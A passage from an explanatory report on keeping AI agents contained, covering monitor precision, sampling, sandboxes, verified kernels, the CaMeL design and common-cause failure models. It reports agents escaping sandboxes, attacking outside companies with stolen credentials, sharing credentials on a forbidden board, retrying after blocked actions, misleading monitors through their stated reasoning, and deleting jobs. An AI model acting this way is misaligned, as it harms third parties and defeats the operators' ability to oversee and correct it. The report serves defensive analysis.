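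The reduction in false alarms depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If the second monitor is a near-copy of the first and clears only half of the harmless runs that the first one flagged, about 500,000 false alarms remain, and only one alarm in 500 is real. Two similar models reading the same record are likely to make the same mistakes. For example, both will flag an agent that is legitimately changing a firewall. A check that uses other evidence, such as the network log or a list of approved changes, is much more likely to clear it.

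Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was a screening system of this kind. Its first scan looked for signs of an internet connection and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude, which looked at what the agent did with the connection and narrowed them to the four known incidents. People spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million would have needed about 770,000 hours. Because the two stages used different evidence, a harmless transcript that contains a web address passes the scan but gives Claude little reason to flag it. The scan alone would have been useless as an alarm for severe attacks, because only seven of the runs it passed, or about one in 1.3 million, were known to contain one.

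Another review at Anthropic took into account who had written the messages. Contractors had used its models for almost a year without the usual filters for dangerous biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and that 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic set those aside, along with transcripts from contractors hired to test its models' defences, which left 62. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in the 62. Checking that many transcripts takes about five hours, so reviewing in stages made the work easy to finish. The review can't show how many dangerous transcripts Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

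The stages that remove false alarms can also remove real ones. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described how it monitors its own staff's use of agents. Its AI monitors flagged between 0.3% and 1.2% of the traffic they read, depending on the monitor. For one monitor, a later stage discarded 95% of the flags and summarised the rest, and researchers read 30 to 50 cases a week. When staff inserted five transcripts of staged misbehaviour into a day's traffic, the later stage passed on four. It also discarded two real incidents, both flagged by the monitors, in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks this happened because the later stage was too focused on the most dangerous kinds of misbehaviour.

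Those flag rates are for single exchanges between the agent and its software, and a run contains many exchanges. If each exchange had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a harmless run of 100 exchanges would have a 63% chance of at least one. False flags probably cluster in certain runs, so the true figure should be lower. Still, if a monitor judges every action in runs of 1,000 actions, it can wrongly flag only about one action in a million if it is to flag just one harmless run in a thousand.

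### Reading a sample

Running a capable model over every transcript is expensive, and many operators read only a random share f of them. A single breach then has a probability f of being in the sample. If the same kind of breach happens k times, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

This is the formula for at least one breach in many runs, but it uses the chance that a reviewer reads a given run instead of the chance that the agent commits a breach. The shares in the table are Anthropic's. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitors read 25% of the consequential actions of common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of everything else. A monitor that sees only the model's output reads 5% of some traffic.

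| Share read | 1 breach | 10 breaches | 100 breaches | 1,000 breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

If breaches occur at rate f, it takes about 3/f repetitions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, for the same reason as in the rule of three. At a rate of 0.2%, that is about 1,500 repetitions.

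Sampling therefore works best against breaches with a common cause. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the forbidden message board in July. Someone reading a random 0.2% of their runs would have had a 91% chance of finding at least one. But at that rate, about 500 breaches happen on average before one turns up in the sample. An operator sampling whole runs at the same rate would almost certainly miss an isolated breach, such as any of Anthropic's three single-run incidents.

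Sampling individual actions gives the monitor a better chance, because a long run contains many of them. The Mythos 5 run had about 1,900 actions, so a monitor that read a random 0.2% of them would have had a 98% chance of reading at least one. But the monitor also has to recognise what it reads, and an agent's stated reasoning can mislead it. Anthropic found that this happened in the Mythos 5 incident, where its monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. At that rate, the chance of reading and flagging at least one action falls to 4%. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the attack lasted about 150 actions and the monitor flagged about half. Reading a random 0.2% of those actions would have given a 14% chance of an alarm, and reading 25% would have made an alarm practically certain.

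Sampling runs at random doesn't improve precision, the proportion of alarms that are true. In the example of a billion runs, reading a random tenth would produce 99 true alarms and 100,000 false ones, the same proportion as before. An operator with too many alarms to handle would miss fewer breaches by ranking the alarms and reading the most serious tenth, as long as the ranking is better than chance.

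The formula also holds only if every run has the same chance of selection. In an incident that rud.is recounts from Anthropic's August report, an employee whose use of AI was outside the monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start helpers that skipped permission checks, and one helper deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. For unmonitored runs like this one, f is zero, so they would never enter the sample, however often they were repeated.

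### Reading everything at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it had monitored nearly all of its internal coding traffic over five months, covering tens of millions of runs. The monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, had access to all of the agent's inputs, actions and reasoning. The company sent more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. The system produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day, and none at the highest level.

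If "tens of millions" means 20 million, a moderate alert came up once in 20,000 runs, which is a manageable workload. This rate can't be compared with Anthropic's much higher flag rates, because OpenAI's figure counts only alerts above a certain severity, while Anthropic's rates cover everything its monitors flagged at an early stage. The number of alerts also doesn't show how precise the monitor is, since a thousand alerts could include 900 real cases of misbehaviour or only 90.

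The absence of top-level alerts is informative because OpenAI monitored so many runs. If the monitor would have caught every such event, then by the rule of three, 20 million runs without one put the upper limit on their rate at about one in 7 million. If it would have caught only half, the limit is about one in 3 million. At either limit, a billion similar runs could still contain hundreds of severe events. The result applies only to internal coding. Four months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, after staff had seen early signs of trouble and not acted on them.

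Less than 0.1% of the coding traffic went unmonitored, mostly from custom or local setups. Out of 20 million runs, that could be as many as 20,000. These runs were not a random sample, since people with unusual setups may also give their agents unusual access.

One objection to OpenAI's approach is that a monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, or even decline to report it. OpenAI responds by having several monitors, including older models, read each run. This should help with blind spots particular to one model, but less with those that come from similar training.

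By September, full monitoring had become universal inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also extended it to all customer use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Customers' work is far more varied than that of OpenAI's own programmers, so both the base rate and the false-positive rate are likely to differ from those of the internal system.

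In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A drop in flags can mean that the agent misbehaves less or that the monitor catches less. Astra kept to its limits better in other OpenAI tests, which supports the first explanation. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when instructed to. Misbehaviour may therefore have fallen by less than half. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in every setting.

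### Blocking an action or finding it afterwards

A monitor can either judge an action before the agent carries it out, and block it if needed, or read the record later. Its mistakes have different consequences in each case.

| | Blocking before the action | Detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Interrupts harmless work | Takes up a reviewer's time |
| Missed breach | The breach goes ahead, though a later review may find it | The breach stays hidden and the opening stays open |

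Low precision is much easier to tolerate in a blocking monitor, because nobody has to investigate every alarm. For the monitor in the example, investigating them all would take 83,000 hours. If it blocked runs instead, it would interrupt about a million harmless runs a year, or one run in a thousand, to stop up to 990 breaches. That is about 1,010 needless interruptions per breach. Blocking is worthwhile if an average breach does more harm than that many interruptions, which is about $5,000 if each interruption costs $5 of somebody's time.

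That calculation assumes a block stops the breach, but an agent may look for another route. Anthropic tested this on its own three incidents with auto mode, a Claude Code feature that checks proposed actions and denies dangerous ones. It also ran its offline monitor, which reads records afterwards, on the same incidents.

| Incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
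| Mythos 5 | 66% | Would probably have missed it |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Would have flagged it |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have flagged it |

When Anthropic replayed the incidents from the point where an action was blocked, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Auto mode did badly on the internal research model, perhaps because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which Anthropic had told the monitor to allow.

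The two monitors missed different incidents, so an operator that acted on an alarm from either would have caught all three. An operator that required both to agree, as in staged screening, would have caught only the Opus 4.7 incident. Requiring agreement produces fewer false alarms but more misses than acting on either alarm. Three incidents are too few to estimate how often one monitor would catch what the other misses.

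The operator's response to a block matters too. Auto mode denies the single action and lets the agent continue. After three denials in a row, it asks the user, who may be tired of such requests by then. A stricter operator could end the run at the first alarm. If each harmful action had even a 7% chance of raising an alarm, and the alarms were independent, this rule would stop 89% of attacks within 30 such actions. But if the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless action in a thousand, the same rule would end 63% of harmless runs of 1,000 actions.

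Anthropic adopted the stricter response for its hacking tests after the July incidents. A new monitor looks for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before that, the company had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of test transcripts after the tests ended. Anthropic reports that the new monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. But it built them knowing what had happened, so this is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds of breach.

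The narrow target helps keep false alarms down. The filters on Claude Fable 5, by contrast, react to the opening instructions of any such hacking exercise, so Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests.

Detecting a breach later lets the reviewer see how the run turned out and take time over it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a 2008 study of the base-rate problem, argues that acting on every alarm costs too much and that ignoring alarms makes a detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. Waiting gives a real intruder time to set off more alarms, which raises the odds that the alarms are genuine. But it also gives the intruder time to do more damage, which is a serious risk with AI agents because they can do a great deal in an hour.

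An operator can wait to review an agent's action only if the action can be undone. In its April report, Anthropic calls after-the-fact monitoring unsuitable for irreversible actions. If an agent deletes a database that has a backup, an alarm the next morning is soon enough, but it is too late if the agent has sent customers' addresses to a stranger.

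## Can a boundary be built that never fails?

Some breaches do their damage before any alarm can help, so an operator would rather have a boundary that no agent can cross. Some engineers think such boundaries exist, and that it is a mistake to assume every boundary has some chance of failing on each run. For example, a computer with no network connection still has none after a billion runs. The probability p of a breach through the network is zero on each run, so the probability of at least one such breach in N runs, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is zero for every N.

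Anthropic designs its products partly on this reasoning. Defences that act on the model make a breach less likely but don't rule it out. In one test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. Claude Code's auto mode misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps. A working network block, by contrast, stops repeated attempts as reliably as it stops the first.

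A breach needs both an opening and an agent that uses it, so a boundary with no openings has a breach rate of zero however capable the agent is. If there is an opening, the rate can rise with every new model. An operator can't tell which case applies from test runs alone, because there will also be no breaches if the boundary has an opening that today's agents can't find. The engineers' objection therefore holds only where the operator has another reason to believe there are no openings, such as physical separation, mathematical proof or a restrictive design.

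### Physical isolation

An air-gapped computer has no wired or wireless link to any outside network. As long as that is true, no agent on it can contact an outside server, no matter what it tries or how often.

The guarantee covers only that route. An agent on an air-gapped machine can still wipe the shop's order database if the database is on that machine, and it can reach any other computer on the same isolated network. The guarantee also holds only if nobody leaves a wireless card in the machine, plugs in a connected device or carries a harmful file across. Stuxnet, a hostile program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems had no internet connection. It probably got in on a removable drive.

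The hardest exception to remove is the agent's output, which has to leave the boundary because people run the agent to get it. If the agent writes software and somebody installs it on a connected machine, the code can do whatever that machine permits. An air gap therefore suits a test that returns a single score much better than a coding job that returns 10,000 lines.

Most sandboxes that people describe as offline aren't air-gapped. The model usually runs in a data centre, so the machine on which the agent acts needs at least a link to the model. Anthropic's August 2026 guidance for outside testers allows that one connection by default, keeps the login for it outside the sandbox, and tells testers to verify the configuration before every test. After files left through a permitted connection to its own servers, Anthropic began treating each address on its approved list as permission to use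 every function available there, rather than treating the list as a filter on destinations.

OpenAI's agents got out through their package server, the only network route they were allowed to use. According to Green, they had been probing for a way out since around April 2026 and used a chain of previously unknown flaws in that server. The escape is evidence against network blocks that allow an exception, but not against air gaps. A pseudonymous forum commenter, deepy, discusses a design closer to an air gap, with two layers of isolation software and no proxy to the internet. Deepy argues that escaping both layers would be much harder than finding a bug in a proxy, but that agents might still coordinate through flaws in shared internal services. Making those services properly read-only should mostly prevent this.

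A setup mistake can bring back the whole risk, as the unnoticed connection did in Anthropic's hacking tests. The risk that matters to an operator is that the gap is missing. Like the chance of any shared flaw, that risk grows with the number of setups rather than the number of runs.

### Verified software

An agent that needs some connections depends on software to block the others, and software has bugs. Formal verification replaces testing with a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input.

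The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the proof, which covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the methods. The team found more than a hundred defects that earlier use and testing had missed.

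Under seL4, a program can access memory or a device only if it holds a capability for it, which is a token that programs cannot forge. Later proofs showed that a program can't change data it has no capability to change, or read data that the system's designer has isolated from it. Even if an agent took over every program in its own compartment a billion times, it would have no way through the kernel to the next compartment.

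The proofs depend on everything beneath the kernel working correctly. The processor must behave as documented, the start-up code must leave the machine in the right state, and no device may write to memory without the kernel's control. The original proof also relied on the compiler being correct, though later work removed that assumption for some processors. Hardware can violate these assumptions. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let programs deduce data they had no permission to read. A kernel can match its specification exactly and still leak data on such a chip. The proofs also don't rule out timing leaks, where one program learns something from how long another takes.

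Verifying the kernel doesn't correct a wrong permission. If the programmer leaves the live database password in the agent's folder, the agent can still read it. The proof also doesn't cover the browser, the package server or the program that filters network traffic, which are usually far bigger than the kernel.

Anthropic's experience suggests that these surrounding parts cause much of the trouble. As of May 2026, the widely used isolation software in its products had held, but the parts Anthropic wrote itself had failed. Three of the flaws that outsiders reported in Claude Code let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, the trust check worked, but a stranger's project could run commands before Claude Code asked the user whether to trust the project.

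But that widely used software isn't formally verified, so its good record may only mean that nobody had yet attacked it with a capable enough agent. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, September 2026) quotes a finding by the security company Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, is not enough to contain an agent skilled at hacking.

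### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

Neither an air gap nor a verified kernel stops an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have, which is what happens in most prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for this problem called CaMeL. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to find the total in a supplier's latest email and send it to the accountant.

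1. One language model reads only the owner's request and writes a short program with three steps: find the email, extract the total, send it to the accountant.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the total.
3. An ordinary piece of software carries out the steps and labels each value with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, that software checks the labels against written policies. If the action would break a policy, it blocks the action or asks the owner.

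The email might contain a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. The second model might follow it, but that model can't send anything, and the first model never sees the email. Because the first model fixed the steps before the second model read the email, the attacker's chance of adding another step is zero, no matter how many times they try.

The attacker can still put a false total in the email, and the accountant would receive it. If the owner had asked the agent to send the total to "the address in the email", the attacker could supply the address, and only a policy on recipients would stop the message. Somebody has to write such policies correctly for every tool. Policies that leave the decision to the user are even weaker, given that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw.

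CaMeL also trusts the user's request. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the harmful instructions arrived as the employee's own request, so CaMeL's first model could have written them into the program. The only protection left would then have been a policy against sending out passwords. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider could also infer a private value from the agent's visible behavior, such as whether it visits a web page a second time. The guarantee also assumes that the software carrying out the steps has no flaws, and the design is somewhat less useful for tasks where the agent has to decide its next step from what it reads.

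### Agents that search for openings

Agents get better at finding openings, and they can keep trying within a single run, so treating the probability of a breach per run, p, as constant may understate the risk.

Persistence alone can greatly raise p. If a boundary has one opening and each attempt on it has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, an agent that gives up after 10 attempts gets through in 0.1% of runs, while one that makes 1,800 gets through in 16%. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its permitted target before it found a real company, so that number is realistic for a long run. Anthropic notes that hacking tests create pressure towards this kind of persistence and that testers run them many thousands of times.

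*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test in which three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, had strong security controls and, unlike the institute's earlier networks, no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building it with a security firm and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

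| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a test in which the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching and responding, and it was smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, but no login credentials. The models had no internet access during the test. The institute says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

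Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under those conditions. The institute had told the models to break in, and getting into a company network is a different task from getting out of a sandbox, so this isn't a breach rate. Still, experts had tried to build a network without an easy way in, and at least one way in remained, though the setup mistake made it easier to reach. An operator who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, would have seen every attack fail. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish one of the institute's easier networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

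Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. The institute's estimate the previous November was 8 months. If a breach rate also doubled every 4.7 months, starting from one in a billion, an operator with a steady billion runs a year would expect about 3 breaches in the first year, 16 in the second and 95 in the third, instead of one each year. Nobody has shown that breach rates follow task length, and the results on Zero Energy suggest that the chance of using a particular opening can jump from near zero to near certainty from one model to the next.

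A model's willingness to cross a boundary can fall as its ability rises, as it did between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's coding jobs. So p can fall too, but only if training keeps improving how models behave when they get stuck.

Operators can also have each new model search for flaws in its sandbox before attackers or accidents expose them. Anthropic asks its outside testers to have the model first examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. This works best on flaws that are fairly easy to find. If an agent finds a flaw once in 10 million runs, 10,000 trial runs have a 99.9% chance of missing it, and a billion ordinary runs will then contain about 100 breaches.

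### Were the 2026 incidents preventable?

Several security experts blame the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic on ordinary carelessness. Aviv Nahum of the company Above Security calls them "preventable security mistakes" in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, also thinks such incidents can be prevented with enough oversight and foresight. He says in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* that OpenAI could have asked its agent to check the sandbox for flaws beforehand and had a second AI system read the agent's outputs.

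Anthropic says several measures could have prevented its own incidents, or at least made them less likely, including checking every path to the internet before the tests began and monitoring the logs in real time. In August it added that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It seems fair to go further and say that blocking the internet connection would have prevented the attacks, since it was never supposed to exist and the models couldn't have reached any real organisations without it.

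OpenAI's case is harder because its agents used flaws that nobody knew about. A check for known flaws would have missed them, but removing the package server's route to the internet would have closed that way out.

This case led Ajeya Cotra of METR to call relying solely on secure test environments a "losing battle". According to Axios, she reasons that agents are growing more capable, and that future ones will try their hardest to find holes if they have the same motivations as OpenAI's did. She wants companies, researchers and governments to develop ways to train models that aren't motivated to cheat on tests, along with rules that apply to every developer.

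The two sides disagree less than it seems, because "preventable" describes one incident at a time. A company with 1,000 settings, each easy to check and each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong. Robert Costello of the security company Merlin Group comes close to this view when he tells Axios that leading AI companies should be designing systems that assume human error.

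Later evidence is mixed. After the incidents, Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal tests. In the tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no model that had broken through the sandbox to reach something outside. It did find configuration mistakes that models had exploited, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. This fits the experts' diagnosis. But Green reports that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after catching an agent that had reached a remote chatbot through a routine network service. Two months of extra attention to containment had not closed every route, as Cotra would predict.

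Green argues that one route stays open even when every sandbox holds. In the passage that Willison reproduces, he points out that OpenAI's agents had already supplied both halves of a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next. One half is text that hijacks an agent, and the other is an agent that carries the text to another agent. Email, Slack or shared documents could replace the package server, and people's personal agents could replace OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI's researchers have found that models will pass on self-copying instructions, though Green knew of no case outside the laboratory by the end of September. If he is right, sandboxing can't be enough for any agent whose job includes reading and writing messages, because the dangerous text travels through a channel that the agent needs.

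### Which routes can be closed

An operator can close some routes outright. Others it can only narrow.

| Route | Can an operator close it? | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection to the internet | Yes, by removing it physically | A connection nobody noticed, or people carrying files across |
| Leaking a password from the sandbox | Yes, by never putting it there | A copy left by mistake |
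| Strangers' text adding steps to a task | Yes, with a design like CaMeL | False content, weak policies, a deceived user |
| Crossing between software compartments | Yes, with a verified kernel, if its assumptions hold | Processor flaws, timing, wrong permissions |
| Unknown flaws in ordinary software | No | Grows with the agents' ability |
| Misuse of a permitted tool or connection | No | Depends on how narrow the permission is and how the agent behaves |
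| Results that people take out and use | No | Depends on how well people check them |

For the first four routes, most of the remaining risk comes from setup mistakes, hardware and people. This risk grows mainly with the number of different setups, and an operator can reduce it by checking each one. The risk from the last three routes grows with the number of runs, and the risk from unknown flaws also grows as models become more capable.

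Small breach rates therefore still add up through whatever routes remain open. An operator with a billion runs a year and a breach rate of one in a million would have about 1,000 breaches a year. If 90% of them went through direct connections and leaked passwords, closing both routes completely would prevent about 900 and leave about 100.

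## Which measures reduce the expected harm most?

An operator that can't close every route has to decide where to spend its effort. One way to compare measures is by expected harm, the average damage that a year of runs causes. It is the product of five factors:

expected harm = runs with risky access × chance of an opening × chance the agent uses it × chance nothing stops it × average damage

Nagaraj and Lee adapt a shorter formula from banking, where the expected loss on a loan is the chance of default times the amount owed times the share of that amount that would be lost. For an agent, they multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius.

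The operator with a billion runs a year and a breach rate of one in a million would have 1,000 breaches a year. The values below are invented to produce that total.

| Factor | Illustrative value | Result so far | Measures that act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with risky access | 100 million a year | 100 million runs | Giving fewer runs live passwords or internet access |
| Chance of an opening | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 openings | Denying network access by default; narrow, short-lived credentials |
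| Chance the agent uses it | 1 in 10 | 10,000 attempts | Alignment training; solvable tasks; clear limits |
| Chance nothing stops it | 1 in 10 | 1,000 breaches | Blocking monitors; limits on actions and spending |
| Average damage | $1.01 million | $1.01 billion | Backups; reversible actions; less data within reach |

Halving any factor halves the harm, so the best measure is whichever cuts its factor by the largest multiple for the money.

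The product of the factors equals the expected harm only if the operator measures each factor among the cases that remain after applying the earlier ones. Multiplying plain averages can greatly underestimate the harm, because the runs most likely to breach often have the most access. Suppose 90% of a billion runs breach once in 10 million and do $1,000 of damage each time, while the other 10% breach once in 100,000 and do $1 million. The expected harm is about $1 billion. Multiplying the number of runs by the average breach rate and by the damage a breach would do, averaged over all runs, gives only about $110 million.

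### Acting on each factor

Taking access away from runs that don't need it works even if we don't know how the agent behaves. If only 10 million of the 100 million runs need their live passwords, taking passwords away from the other 90 million could remove up to 90% of the harm. It will remove less if the 10 million that keep them are the riskiest runs, which is quite likely.

Default network blocks and better credentials give agents fewer ways to break in. OpenAI reports that one of its agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that they gave it write access to the platform. Read-only credentials would have been much less useful to the agent, since the intrusion began with an upload. Credentials that lasted only an hour would probably have expired before the agent found them. Shortening a credential's life from 90 days to an hour cuts how long a leaked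 copy works by a factor of 2,160, though it does little against an agent that steals a fresh credential and uses it immediately.

Whether an agent exploits a security gap depends partly on its task. On 8 May 2026, four days before the first note on the package server, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but its sandbox blocked internet access. It worked on the task for a long time and tried to get out through the package server, but failed. Anthropic now asks outside testers for two changes that take little effort. It asks them to confirm that every exercise has a solution, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the setup, which may be false.

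Training can greatly raise or lower the same factor. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with steps made easy so that it would measure willingness more than skill. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained on exercises that reward cheating carried it out in 38% of runs.

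A limit on actions or spending can stop a run even if no one recognises a breach. In Anthropic's records, Opus 4.7 first found the real company at action 1,816, and the internal research model turned to machines near its target at action 764. A limit of 700 actions would have ended both runs before then. But Mythos 5 had committed to its plan by action 67, so the limit would not have prevented that incident, and it would also cut off a lot of legitimate work. The early version of Opus 4.6 stopped only when it ran out of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

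### How safeguards combine

If two safeguards each miss 1% of attempts, and their misses are independent, both miss the same attempt only once in 10,000. Safeguards often fail together, though. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the model that reliability engineers most often use to allow for this, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a share β (beta) of each safeguard's failures has a common cause that defeats all the safeguards at once. If each safeguard misses a share m of attempts, the chance that both miss is

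((1 − β)m)² + βm

With m at 1% and β at 10%, the first term is 0.0081% and the second is 0.1%. The total is about one in 900, and common causes account for more than nine-tenths of it. For the operator with 10,000 attempts a year, these two safeguards would let through about 11, compared with about one if they were independent.

| Safeguards, each missing 1% | Independent | A tenth of failures share a cause |
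|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in a million | 1 in 999 |

A third safeguard adds almost no protection here. Reducing β from 10% to 1% would help far more, because two safeguards would then miss only about one attempt in 5,000.

The model is too pessimistic about a third safeguard that works in a completely different way. For example, a misleading explanation that fools two monitors doesn't help an agent get a password that was never in the sandbox. The model suits safeguards with similar failure rates. When the rates differ, engineers use their geometric mean, but Rausand and Lundteigen warn that the result can be unrealistic if the rates are far apart. Suppose a sandbox fails once in 10,000 attempts and a monitor misses one in four. With β at 10%, the extended formula predicts that both fail together about once in 1,900 attempts,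 which is impossible because the sandbox alone fails less often than that.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, gives values of β from 0.5% to 5% for the units that make decisions and from 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that act on their signals. These values come from a 37-question checklist whose scores critics find somewhat arbitrary. An older checklist gives values up to 30%. Nobody appears to have measured β for the safeguards around AI agents, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. An agent's alignment and the monitor that reads its reasoning can fail for the same reason, as they did when Mythos 5's claims about a simulation misled Anthropic's offline monitor. That monitor would have flagged the internal research model's run, but probably only because the model's own output identified the harm, and a monitor that depends on an agent's honesty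 adds little protection against a dishonest one.

Rausand and Lundteigen recommend lowering β by separating safeguards, making them different from each other and keeping the design simple. The last two aims can conflict, because a more varied system is more complex and gives maintenance staff more ways to make mistakes. Since July, OpenAI has separated its safeguards by using one set of controls to limit network access at the sandbox and another to do so independently at the surrounding cluster of computers. It has also added controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. Both layers could still fail for the same reason if the same team configured them from the same mistaken list of approved destinations.

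### Why the worst cases dominate

The average damage of $1.01 million could come from a very uneven set of breaches. These figures are invented too.

| Breaches in a year | Damage from each | Total damage |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | $1,000 | $990,000 |
| 9 | $1 million | $9 million |
| 1 | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Capping the loss from each breach at $10 million would save $990 million, or 98% of the expected loss, without preventing any breaches. Halving the number of breaches of every size would save half the expected loss, about $505 million. Preventing all 990 of the smallest breaches would save about 0.1%.

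An operator may not know that its losses follow this pattern. If one breach in a thousand costs $1 billion, there is a 37% chance that a year with 1,000 breaches will include none of that size. The operator would then record losses of about $10 million and might conclude that the average breach costs $10,000, about a hundredth of the true figure.

A cap on the damage has to come from the design of the system. Suppose the billion-dollar breach exposes the records of 100 million customers, at a cost of $10 each. If the credentials in any one run give access to only a million records, that run can do at most $10 million of damage. Backups similarly limit the damage from deletion, though they don't help with disclosure.

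Limits on single runs fail when agents pool their access. A hundred agents that share their credentials could still reach all 100 million records, and OpenAI's agents posted stolen credentials on their message board for others to use. The operator therefore also needs limits on the whole fleet, such as a cap on how many customer records all its agents together can read in an hour.

The size of the worst case also depends on whose losses the operator counts. The July attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products, so counting only those would have put the damage at almost nothing, even though Hugging Face had an intruder in its production systems. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, firms whose breaches can spread to one another invest too little in prevention, and the shortfall grows with how far the damage can reach.

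### Calculating the risk of a failure path

The invented numbers above show how the product behaves, but an operator needs figures for its own systems. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a way to calculate them. They start with a failure path, the sequence of parts through which a fault spreads. In one example, a warehouse robot's corrupted sensor reading corrupts its data, delays its decisions past a deadline for stopping, and ends in a collision. The risk of the path is

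risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) / control effectiveness

Amplification measures how far the damage spreads. Control effectiveness is the chance of catastrophe under a baseline policy divided by the chance under the operator's controls. Both chances come from a model of how quickly a system moves between states such as compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. The robot's control effectiveness is 1.53, because its controls lower the chance of catastrophe within three-quarters of a second from about 77% to 51%. For a bank's agent that processes loan documents, control effectiveness is 1.34, because the controls lower the chance from about 30% to 22%.

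The framework's strength is that a control counts only if it lies on the failure path and makes catastrophe less likely, whereas many risk scores rely on an expert's opinion of how good a control is. Karim and colleagues also weaken one control at a time to find which matters most. For the robot, the risk rises most when response or detection is weak, and for the bank's agent, when detection is weak. An operator could do the same to choose between, say, a better monitor and faster shutdown.

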